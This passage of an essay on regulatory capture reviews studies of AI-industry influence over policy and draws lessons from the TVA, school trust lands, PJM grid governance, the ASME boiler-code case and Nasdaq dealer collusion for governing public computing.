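In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a longer list of 27 patterns and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

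Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, shared at least one pattern in 44, and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not settle, which left 249 instances across all but 11 of the articles. Because they agreed so little at first, another pair of coders might well have reached a different total.

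The most common patterns concerned public debate and the avoidance of existing law. Birhane and colleagues found companies disregarding the law in 17% of articles and stretching its meaning in 14%. They also found arguments used to justify industry's position in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) or amounts to red tape (15%).

Many of these patterns are not capture in the sense used here. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it hasn't changed any public body's decisions, and a regulator or court may still act against it. The list also includes companies' public complaints of unfair treatment, which we would expect under Peltzman's model whether or not an industry has captured its regulator.

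The researchers say that their study describes reported behaviour and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They nevertheless urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The counts alone do not justify that view, though there may be good reasons for it.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and staff moves appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The Reuters set is itself skewed, because the researchers kept only articles with words such as "antitrust", "regulat-" or "Musk" in the title. Journalists write about lawsuits, summits and quarrels but rarely about a committee that adopts a company's draft without a dispute, so a sample of news can exaggerate open conflict and miss quiet influence.

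### What people tell federal agencies

US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

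In their comments to agencies, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did, which suggests that firms were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so firms may be leaving the formal argument to their associations.

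Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone can capture regulators through information. That seems right within limits, but citations are a poor measure of the knowledge that gives developers their advantage. A company that describes its own unpublished safety tests has nothing to cite, and the study excluded supplementary reports attached to comments.

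Commenters of every kind cited their own work, and 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities, although the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

The comments also complicate Olson's prediction that people with little at stake will stay away. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of these. In Australia's public consultation on AI, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms 24%, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). Sending a short comment takes an hour or less, so Olson's argument has little force there and applies much better to a 30-page technical submission or two years of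 committee meetings.

Taking part in rulemaking doesn't always change the rule. Tran and colleagues describe work by Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

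### Five channels at work

**Information.** A firm that knows more than officials can choose what to tell them. One of Wei's interviewees gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI published less about than its earlier models.

Industry can also influence officials earlier, through the research they read. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that companies already manipulate research on information technologies. They compare this with the soda industry, which paid for distracting accounts of sugar's health effects.

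**Staff moves.** An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on future employers, and a former official brings contacts and knowledge of how decisions get made. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, helped to found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. He had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry while in office, so his case is a better example of a former official's influence than of an official going easy on future employers.

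AI companies continue to hire people from government. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reports that OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team and credits him with designing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, keeps a list, first published in August, of former Biden officials who now work in the industry (Beaty 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). These hires show that firms value people with government experience, but they are weak evidence about the decisions those people made in office, unless the job was already a prospect at the time.

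Donations can help a friendly candidate win, and the threat of a well-funded opponent can make other politicians cautious. In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of super PACs (campaign committees that can raise unlimited sums) spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First wants stricter rules and reported spending more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

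Public First and Leading the Future fought their largest contest in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who designed the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost despite the larger sum spent supporting him. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them held safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

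The two networks disagree about regulation, which is better for the public than a single network with one set of demands. But both depend largely on technology money, and neither exists to represent university laboratories that need computing time or patients who rely on medical AI standards.

**Agenda-setting.** A firm that supplies the first workable draft of a rule can influence the result without winning every argument, because everyone else is then amending its text. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI* describes a strategy that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". The company encourages large states to adopt similar rules, which may then serve as a national standard while Congress is deadlocked. It has already helped to shape AI transparency laws in California and New York, and it hired more staff for this work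 in September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*).

Consistent state rules could serve the public too, so the strategy itself is not evidence of capture. Capture through agenda-setting is hard to show because it leaves little trace. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 for ideas about technology and the public interest that favour industry. A transcript can show which ideas dominated a hearing, but the senators may have held them before any company spoke, and it does not include proposals that nobody made.

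An advisory seat lets a firm see drafts early, object before positions are settled and answer other people's objections. The European Union gave model developers such a role in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the nine-month process, and more than a thousand participants contributed. But the AI Act gave developers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Toward the end, critics complained that several large American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text.

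### Is any of this capture?

The European code is the strongest candidate among these examples because it produced a decision and can be compared with earlier drafts. Its public purpose comes from the AI Act, which aims both to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and to promote the use of AI. The first test therefore has an answer, but a disputed one, since a weaker clause might help promote the use of AI.

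The second test is whether decisions moved toward a narrow interest. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say that each draft was weaker than the last, until the protections for human rights became optional. If that is right, the text moved toward what the developers wanted. But an early draft may go beyond what the law requires, in which case a later, weaker draft may be closer to the charter.

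The third test is whether the developers caused the change, and the evidence is not enough to tell. Complaints about access do not show which clauses changed because of it. The Commission also had its own reasons to want a code that companies would sign. Twenty-four developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. The law also intended some of the developers' influence by giving them the leading role, much as Congress had told the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the railways' finances.

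None of the three main studies can show how much industry influence changed decisions, because none has data on what officials would have decided without it. Interviews and news reports can suggest where to look for influence, and records of comments show what firms were willing to put in writing.

A better design would compare clauses within a single document. Suppose developers objected to 20 clauses in a first draft and ignored another 20, and officials later weakened 12 of the first group but only 4 of the second. Officials tend to soften drafts anyway. Judging by the second group, they would have weakened about 4 of the contested clauses without any objections, so the objections could explain about 8 of the 12. Even this would overstate the developers' influence if they had objected mainly to badly written clauses that officials would have fixed without prompting. A researcher would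 need the successive drafts and a dated record of who asked for what, which a public body could publish at little cost.

### The need for expertise

Defenders of industry's role usually argue that regulators need knowledge only the firms have. Dickinson adds that this knowledge is scattered across the industry, is sometimes too tacit to write down, and goes out of date quickly. US agencies are also badly short of AI specialists, partly because they cannot match private salaries. On this view, a standards body that kept developers at a distance would write rules that are impractical or require tests for the wrong dangers.

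This is a good reason to consult companies, and it also changes how some of the critics' evidence can be read. A former congressional staffer told Wei that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That expertise improves the law if the extreme version is unworkable. But it may be capture if the experts have absorbed the outlook of the companies that paid for their posts, as companies do for some posts in Congress, and the vote would look the same either way.

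The defence is weaker as an argument for giving firms control, because a body can require developers to hand over test results without letting them decide which results count, and it can ask outsiders to check the results. The same staffer said that evidence from a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former officials mixed useful information with points that suited the company. Officials with no other source could not have told the two apart.

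Other sources also depend partly on industry. Academic researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models, which gives them a reason to choose questions the company finds useful. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend public AI infrastructure and independent funding for universities and auditors. Shared public compute could give regulators experts who don't depend on the regulated firms, provided that researchers get enough of it and can use it to study topics its suppliers would rather they avoid.

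## What happened to earlier bodies that ran shared resources?

Whether researchers get enough time on a public computer depends on who controls the allocation. American public bodies have faced the same problem with electricity, farmland and the power grid, and three of these cases are documented in enough detail to be judged by the tests for capture.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, make fertiliser and generate electricity in one of the poorest regions of the United States. Under its founding act, power projects were meant mainly to benefit the people of the region, particularly household and rural customers. Three directors appointed by the president ran the agency. One of them, Harcourt Morgan, a former president of the University of Tennessee, took charge of farming policy.

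The directors believed that a federal agency should work through institutions that people in the valley already knew, which they called the "grass-roots" approach. The agency therefore gave much of its fertiliser programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose county agents chose the farms that would test it. Local farmers' associations handled the fertiliser and by 1949 served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties.

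Philip Selznick developed his idea of co-optation by studying the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) during the Second World War, and published his findings in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence. An agency co-opts people formally when it gives them public roles, such as committee seats, so that they share responsibility for its work. It co-opts them informally when it lets a powerful group influence its decisions without acknowledging it. The TVA's farmers' associations had a public role but little say over policy. The land-grant colleges had real influence, as did their ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mostly for better-off farmers.

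The arrangement helped the TVA, which needed allies in the valley and in Congress because private power companies were fighting it in court. Selznick argued that the TVA changed its policies in exchange for this support. It had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them for conservation and public use. Its agricultural staff, who were close to the colleges, objected to taking farmland out of private hands, and the agency cut back its purchases. The same staff resisted two other federal agencies, the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration, even though the latter lent money to poor tenant farmers. The programme also ran through the white colleges and left out the Black ones.

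Later sociologists have questioned Selznick's account of the TVA. Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that Selznick dwelt on how organisations betray democratic aims and neglected the conditions under which they keep to them. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) explains the TVA's early history through New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If Colignon is right, the word "co-optation" overstates the agency's control over the bargain. The timing also fits Selznick's theory imperfectly, because Harcourt Morgan joined the board in its first year, so the farm colleges had an ally on the board before the agency had much need to win their support.

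The land policy is the best evidence of capture. The agency's early purchases provide a baseline for the second test, and Selznick traced the retreat to a particular group, which largely meets the third. The first test is harder to meet because the act also required the TVA to improve farming and cooperate with farmers, and it let the directors decide how much land to buy. Capture of the farm and land programmes is therefore likely but open to dispute.

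The evidence does not extend to electricity. According to Barnes's *TVA After 40 Years*, home customers in Tennessee paid over five cents per kilowatt-hour in 1933 and about a quarter of that in 1972. Given such a large benefit, any capture was probably weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense, and closing the TVA would have been a mistake.

No court or supervisor reversed the arrangement with the colleges. Electricity came to dominate the TVA's work, so the farm alliance mattered less, but the agency did not become more answerable to local people. American Heritage reports that by the 1970s, farmers, ratepayers and owners of strip-mined land were in revolt against the TVA while national politicians were citing it as a model.

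### School trust lands

Unlike tenant farmers in the Tennessee Valley, who had no legal claim on the TVA's fertiliser programme, American schools have a legal claim on some public land. As new states joined the Union, Congress gave most of them land in each township to support public schools. The 1910 act that allowed Arizona and New Mexico to become states had unusually detailed terms. It required them to hold the land in trust, appraise it before selling or leasing it, and get its full value.

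A trust is a legal arrangement in which a trustee manages property for a beneficiary. The trustee owes the beneficiary loyalty and may not use the property to help anyone else, even for a good cause. Other states had sold their trust land outright, but an Arizona state commission advised against doing so. It wanted each parcel to go to its "highest and best use", according to the Arizona State Land Department's *History of Arizona State Trust Land*.

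State land boards and commissioners controlled the land under laws that the legislature wrote. They dealt mostly with the ranchers, miners and timber companies that used it. A rancher's living could depend on one lease, while the rent made up a tiny part of any school's budget, so Olson's theory would predict cheap leases. Courts later found such favourable terms in several states. To help farmers, Oklahoma's legislature set low rents on school land and low interest rates on loans from school funds. Arizona charged mining companies a flat royalty of 5%, whatever a deposit was worth. Washington let timber companies out of contracts they had signed before wood prices fell. Idaho told its land board to consider the state's livestock industry when choosing between bidders for grazing leases.

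The best-known case on the trust duty, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lassen v. Arizona ex rel. Arizona Highway Department* (1967), involved a highway department rather than ranchers. The department wanted to build roads across Arizona's school land without paying. When the land commissioner, Obed Lassen, made rules that required payment of the full appraised value, the department sued him. The state's highest court sided with the department, reasoning that good roads make the remaining land more valuable.

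Suppose a road takes land worth $100,000 and adds $150,000 to the value of the trust land beside it. Under the Arizona court's reasoning, the schools would receive no money, because the gain exceeds the value of the land taken. The US Supreme Court reversed and held that the state must pay the land's full value in cash, $100,000 in this example, with no deduction for the gain. It did not require the department to buy the land at public auction.

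In *Lassen* the trustee defended the trust, but in later cases the beneficiaries' allies had to do it. Oklahoma's teachers' association sued over the cheap loans and leases and won in 1982. Washington's highest court struck down the timber law in 1984. Arizona's teachers' association and a group of taxpayers defeated the flat mining royalty in the state's highest court, and the US Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1989. In Idaho, an environmental group that had bid for grazing leases persuaded the state's highest court in 1999 that the constitution required the best return for the schools, regardless of the livestock industry's needs.

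An enforceable duty makes capture easier to correct because the beneficiary does not have to prove that capture occurred. Someone who wants to show that ranchers captured a land board must establish what the ranchers did and whether it changed the board's decisions. A beneficiary who sues for breach of trust need only show that the board leased or sold the land for less than it was worth, so the third test does not apply. The duty also binds the legislature. The Interstate Commerce Commission was often following its statute when it protected truckers, so its decisions did not depart from its charter. A land board that follows a statute can still be in breach, because the terms of the land grant and the state constitution rank above ordinary law.

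Someone must still sue to enforce the duty. One school has little to gain from a higher grazing rent, and the Arizona and Oklahoma suits went ahead because teachers had already organised for other reasons. Lessees can also gain from a lease despite the duty. In a 1976 case about a cattle company's lease, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company with a fairly priced lease could claim value that the lease gained later.

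Some scholars doubt that the duty is as firm as *Lassen* suggests. In *School Trust Lands*, Fairfax, Souder and Goldenman (1992) point out that the decision relied entirely on the enabling act and Congress's intent. They argue that states joined the Union through a broader and less tidy set of documents, and that states and Congress have often changed these bargains. In 1996, Colorado's voters loosened the duty by amending the state constitution so that the land board would seek reasonable income and good stewardship over time instead of the most revenue. Several school districts sued and lost.

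By the three tests, the purpose of the trusts is unusually clear, and market value provides a baseline that most public bodies lack. The land boards and legislatures departed from that purpose in ways that helped specific industries. Some capture is probable, but whether the industries caused the departures is less certain, because the courts corrected the results without having to settle the cause. Washington's timber law is hard to imagine without pressure from timber companies, but a legislature worried about jobs in a recession might have passed it without being asked.

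### PJM and the power grid

PJM Interconnection plans and runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, serving 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It also runs the markets where power plants sell their output. Its members include power companies and large electricity users, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. Under its founding agreement, the board is responsible for keeping the grid safe and reliable and the market competitive, and for preventing any member or group of members from having "undue influence" over operations.

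PJM's nine board members hold formal authority and may not have worked for a PJM member in the previous two years. But PJM's members elect the board, and in May 2025 they voted out its chair. The board can propose changes to PJM's tariff to FERC after consulting the members, but it needs their approval to change the rules on energy markets and transmission planning, unless it can prove to FERC that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable.

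PJM sorts its members into five sectors, as PJM's *Membership & Sector Selection* explains. They are transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors (the local utilities), end-use customers and "other suppliers", such as power traders. Each sector has one vote, which it splits in proportion to its members' votes for and against. PJM's *Operating Agreement Revisions for MC Resolutions Proposal* (2021) gives the threshold. If f is the share in favour within each sector, a motion passes when

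f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅ > 0.667 × 5 = 3.335

Two invented votes show how this works.

| Sector | Vote A, share in favour | Vote B, share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 85% | 40% |
| Generation owners | 85% | 40% |
| Other suppliers | 85% | 40% |
| Electric distributors | 85% | 100% |
| End-use customers | 0% | 100% |
| Total out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

In vote A, the rule passes even though every end-use customer opposes it. In vote B, all the distributors and customers support a rule, but it fails because they would need an average of more than 44.5% support in the other three sectors. Any two sectors that unanimously oppose a rule can block it, because the other three can add up to no more than 3.

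A sector's weight doesn't depend on how many members it has, so about a dozen transmission owners count for as much as roughly 325 other suppliers. The public offices that represent household customers sit in the end-use sector and hold about 7.6% of the total vote. In lower committees, where a company's affiliates also vote, one group of affiliated generation companies has 26 votes, compared with 14 for all 14 consumer offices combined.

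In October 2011, PJM members held a vote similar to vote B. It concerned the rules of the capacity market, in which PJM pays power plants years ahead to be available when demand is high. Yoo (2016), in *Voting Behavior in PJM Regional Transmission Organization*, reports that all six options failed, including leaving the rules alone. The most popular option scored 3.113, with support from every customer and distributor but only a third of transmission owners, about a quarter of generation owners and half of the other suppliers.

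Yoo's model shows why agreement was so difficult. The auction's price depends mainly on two points that PJM sets in advance. Write b for the price when supply slightly exceeds the target, and a for the maximum price, which applies when supply is four percentage points lower. If supply is α points below the first level, the price is

P = b + (α/4)(a − b)

A change in the rules therefore moves the price by (α/4)·da + (1 − α/4)·db. Generators gain if this sum is positive, and the distributors and customers who pay them gain if it is negative. Most transmission owners also own power plants and retail businesses. In Yoo's data, those with a lot of generation tended to side with generators.

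The voting record largely supports the model, which assumes that each side votes only for its own profit. Yoo examined 26 votes between 2011 and 2014 and found that customers and distributors formed a bloc, with more than 85% of its firms on the same side in 23 of them. Suppliers were not similarly united in that period.

Later research found a second bloc, made up of generation and transmission owners. Blumsack (2026), in *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network*, summarises work showing that both blocs have stopped changes they disliked. Suppliers blocked reforms that might have lowered capacity costs, and buyers blocked reforms that might have raised them. Blumsack concludes that the research does not show any one group consistently winning in the main committee. About 60% of eligible members never voted there in thirteen years.

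Other scholars whom Blumsack cites think the system favours the established companies that designed it. Both views can be right, because a system in which almost everyone can block changes protects whoever benefits from the current rules. Johnson, Lenhart and Blumsack (2023) trace PJM's troubles to a change in its role. PJM began as a technical operator, then took on more duties, including running markets that allocate large sums of money, and its membership grew.

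Data centres made these problems urgent. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Utility Dive reports that capacity prices jumped in 2024 because demand was growing faster than supply, and that some utilities raised their rates by 20% or more.

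Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took legal action against PJM that December and won a lower cap on capacity prices. His office estimates that the cap saved customers $8.3 billion in one 2025 auction and $9.9 billion in the next. But a cap also weakens the incentive to build power plants. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

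PJM then planned an emergency purchase of new capacity, which FERC suspended for five months, partly over how to divide the cost between areas. FERC also rejected a PJM rule that would have made large new users find extra power or lose supply first in an emergency, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains. FERC said states should decide whom to cut off. So some of the harm to household customers came from FERC, PJM's supervisor, or from supply and demand. Amazon was the only data-centre company with a vote at PJM in mid-2026.

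The dispute over PJM's governance is better evidence of capture. In July 2026 FERC's chair, Laura Swett, told PJM that it faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and must agree on reforms by the end of September. PJM (2026) proposed that members' votes become advisory and that board members serve a single nine-year term. It also offered to send the states' joint proposals on power supply to FERC if a simple majority of members agreed. Under the existing rules, members had to vote on whether to give up some of their power.

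PJM's members rejected its plan and approved one that a group of members had written. *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians’ Hands on the Grid* (Willis), a commentary from a gas-industry newsletter, describes the legal text they passed on 18 November. The text gives states a vote on the committee that nominates board members, extends board terms from three years to four, and adds the agreement's first mention of the public interest. But a state proposal needs two-thirds of the members' weighted vote to reach FERC, so any two united sectors could stop it. *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) reports that the states' organisations had already told PJM they found the plan unsatisfactory. FERC has yet to decide whether to accept the plan.

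In support of the members' position, Willis argues that companies with billions invested in the grid should have a large say in how it is run, and that governors facing re-election are tempted to change the rules whenever prices rise. Kelliher, a former chair of FERC, raises a legal objection to giving states more power, arguing in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that states cannot hold the right to file proposals with the commission under that section. But Blumsack points to two other regional grid operators that already share filing rights with their states.

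PJM does not meet the second test for capture on ordinary market rules, because the two blocs have blocked each other and no single interest has moved decisions its way for long. The board has also overruled the members' process at times. For example, it proposed the price caps itself, and in 2022 it intervened to keep customers in one area from paying more than four times what they should have for capacity. But one FERC commissioner, David LaCerte, told the July conference that fear of dismissal had kept board members from using their powers.

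The case for capture is much stronger for the November package. The charter forbids undue influence by members, PJM's own plan provides a baseline, and the members' votes plainly caused the result. The package could meet all three tests if FERC accepts it and it lasts, although the members who wrote it include companies whose interests conflict on almost everything else.

### What carries over to computing time

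Computing time, like school land, has a market price. Companies rent out chips by the hour, so an outsider can compare what a public centre charges its commercial customers with what they would pay elsewhere. A centre with 15,000 chips has about 131 million chip-hours a year. If it sold 40% of them to companies at a dollar an hour below the market rate, the discount would be worth about $53 million a year. A charter could let research users sue over such a discount without evidence of lobbying, but they could not do so if the prices stayed confidential.

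The same duty would not work for dividing computing time between researchers. Selling to the highest bidder usually suits schools, which want money from their land, but it would defeat the purpose of giving researchers time they could not otherwise afford. A court could check whether a centre had followed its own procedures or let someone with a conflict of interest judge an application, but it would have no good way to decide whether climate modelling should get more hours than protein research.

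Lawsuits are also slow. More than a year passed between the Arizona court's decision and the reversal in *Lassen*. The delay did the schools little harm because the land was still there. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, and nobody can recover computing time that went to the wrong user. A body that runs shared compute needs faster remedies, such as regular audits and an outside official who can stop a contract before it starts.

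The effect of PJM's voting rules on a computing body would depend on what happens when members cannot agree. Suppose a centre's founding agreement gives companies half of its computing time, and five equal groups must pass any change by two-thirds. Two united groups could keep that split in place indefinitely. If the split expired every two years unless members renewed it by the same vote, those two groups could block its renewal but could not renew it on their own. A veto can also protect researchers if they make up two of the five groups and the starting terms favour them.

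An electricity grid must match supply to demand at every moment, and most households cannot switch to another grid. Computing jobs can usually wait a day, so a body that runs shared computing has less reason than a grid body to give its operator emergency powers or accept a rushed contract. However, users who can afford to leave a computing centre may do so, leaving behind those with the least money to oppose its decisions.

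Taxpayers who fund public computing are also less likely than electricity customers to notice a problem. PJM's members had been deadlocked for years before governors took a serious interest, which they did because voters' electricity bills went up. Taxpayers receive no monthly bill for public computing, or anything similar, that would alert them if a centre overpaid its suppliers.

The TVA's experience matters most where a computing programme relies on universities to choose who gets time. Large universities have the staff to run such a system, as the farm colleges did, but they also have their own researchers to look after. Small colleges could have no part in choosing who benefits, like the Black colleges in the Tennessee Valley. Favouritism would be easier to detect than it was in the 1930s, because a computing centre automatically records who ran each job and how long it took. Selznick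 had to study the TVA from the inside to find out whom its farm programme served. A researcher could find out whom a computing centre served in a few days, if the centre released its usage records.

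## What happened when industries wrote and policed their own rules?

A computing centre's records can show whom it served, but no such records exist for a safety rule, so people may learn only after a lawsuit or an accident whether the rule protects the public or the firms that wrote it. This happened in three American industries that partly regulated themselves: boiler parts, stockbroking and aircraft.

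### A boiler code used against a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a private nonprofit that publishes more than 400 technical codes. In the early 1980s more than 10,000 volunteers sat on its committees, officially as individuals and not on behalf of their employers. By then 46 states had adopted its boiler code, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982).

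A boiler that runs dry can explode, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades with a float-operated model. Its small rival Hydrolevel sold one with an electric probe. Bubbling water kept tripping the probe, so Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds. In early 1971 a major buyer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel.

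John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, had played a leading role in writing this part of the code and was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted it. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive of a boiler insurance company whose owner soon afterwards bought McDonnell & Miller. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp* recounts that McDonnell & Miller's sales chief, Eugene Mitchell, thought of asking ASME for a ruling, and that the three men discussed the idea over dinner. James drafted a letter, Hardin suggested changes and Mitchell signed it. The letter, which did not mention Hydrolevel, asked whether a cut-off could include a time delay, so that it operated after the water had dropped out of sight.

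ASME's secretary received thousands of such questions a year. When one needed more than a form letter, he passed it to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee. In this case the chairman was Hardin, who had helped write the question. ASME's procedures let him answer it alone as long as the answer was "unofficial". Seventeen days after the date on Mitchell's letter, ASME replied on its own letterhead that a time delay would give "no positive assurance" against a dangerous drop in the water level.

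In *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained what was wrong with this answer. The code required the fuel to stop by the time the water fell to a certain level, and a device with a delay can meet that requirement if the installer mounts it high enough. If the water in a leaking boiler falls an inch a minute, it falls an inch and a half during a 90-second delay, so a probe two inches above the limit still stops the fuel in time.

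McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel learned of it in early 1972 from a former customer and asked for a correction. James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, stayed out of its discussion but helped draft a critical part of the reply. In June, ASME said that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time. According to *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011), many potential customers still believed that the product broke the code, and Hydrolevel eventually filed for bankruptcy.

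James's part in the letter became public only when he described it at a Senate antitrust hearing, and Hydrolevel sued in 1975. McDonnell & Miller and the insurer settled for a total of $800,000. ASME refused to settle, arguing that the two volunteers had acted for their employers and that the society had gained nothing, though its lawyer conceded to the U.S. Supreme Court that "the loaded letter got a loaded response".

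The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. It held that an organisation is liable under antitrust law for people who act with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders have good reason to think they speak for it. Buyers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety. The justices rejected a rule that would have made ASME liable only for conduct it had approved, because the society could then have protected itself by knowing as little as possible about its committees. *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability* notes that the court had never decided this question in an antitrust case. After a second trial on damages, ASME paid about $4.75 million.

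ASME then required at least five people to review each interpretation, up from two, and began publishing its answers instead of sending them only to the person who had asked. It also required committee members to sign conflict-of-interest rules.

The case fits the first and third tests for capture, because the code's purpose was plain and the evidence that McDonnell & Miller caused the false reading is far stronger than in most allegations of capture. It fits the second less well, because the false reading concerned one paragraph, appeared in one letter, and stood for 13 months without any change to the code. This was an abuse of office inside ASME, too brief to count as capture of the society. It could have lasted much longer if the victim had been less determined than Hydrolevel, a single company with its whole business at stake. If James and Hardin had loosened the rule for everyone, the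 losers would have been people who lived near boilers, and they would probably never have heard of the letter.

### The dealers who policed Nasdaq

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had more power than ASME because federal law made it responsible for disciplining its own members. It was a self-regulatory organization supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates financial markets. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market.

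On Nasdaq, competing dealers each quoted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as small as 12.5 cents.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), Christie and Schultz examined quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers set prices freely, odd eighths such as $20⅛ should be roughly as common as even eighths such as $20¼. In 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the spread between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 of these shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of 12.5 cents. Trading activity and the other usual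 influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz could not rule out tacit collusion.

Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on the second day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths much more, and average spreads fell by nearly half. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on 24 May an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads. Either way, the dealers could evidently afford smaller spreads.

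Another economic study, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, disputed the charge of collusion. It attributed the pattern to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to chosen dealers whatever those dealers are quoting, so a dealer wins little extra business by offering a better price. This is a reasonable account of why dealers competed weakly, but it doesn't explain what the SEC found in thousands of hours of taped telephone calls. In its 1996 report, the SEC described dealers who made harassing calls to others that narrowed a spread, or refused to trade with them. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid.

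The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. Many traders had learned the practice from senior colleagues as an "ethic" or a "tradition". This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, except that industry members enforced the culture on each other by telephone.

NASD had known about the practice for years. At a June 1990 meeting, members of its Trading Committee described the "ethic" and the calls that enforced it. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for a dealers' trade association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive reported the pattern and the peer pressure in a memorandum that went to NASD's executive management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. NASD still did not investigate. After the 1994 study, it publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the finding. One agreement with an outside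 economist let NASD block publication for $1,000.

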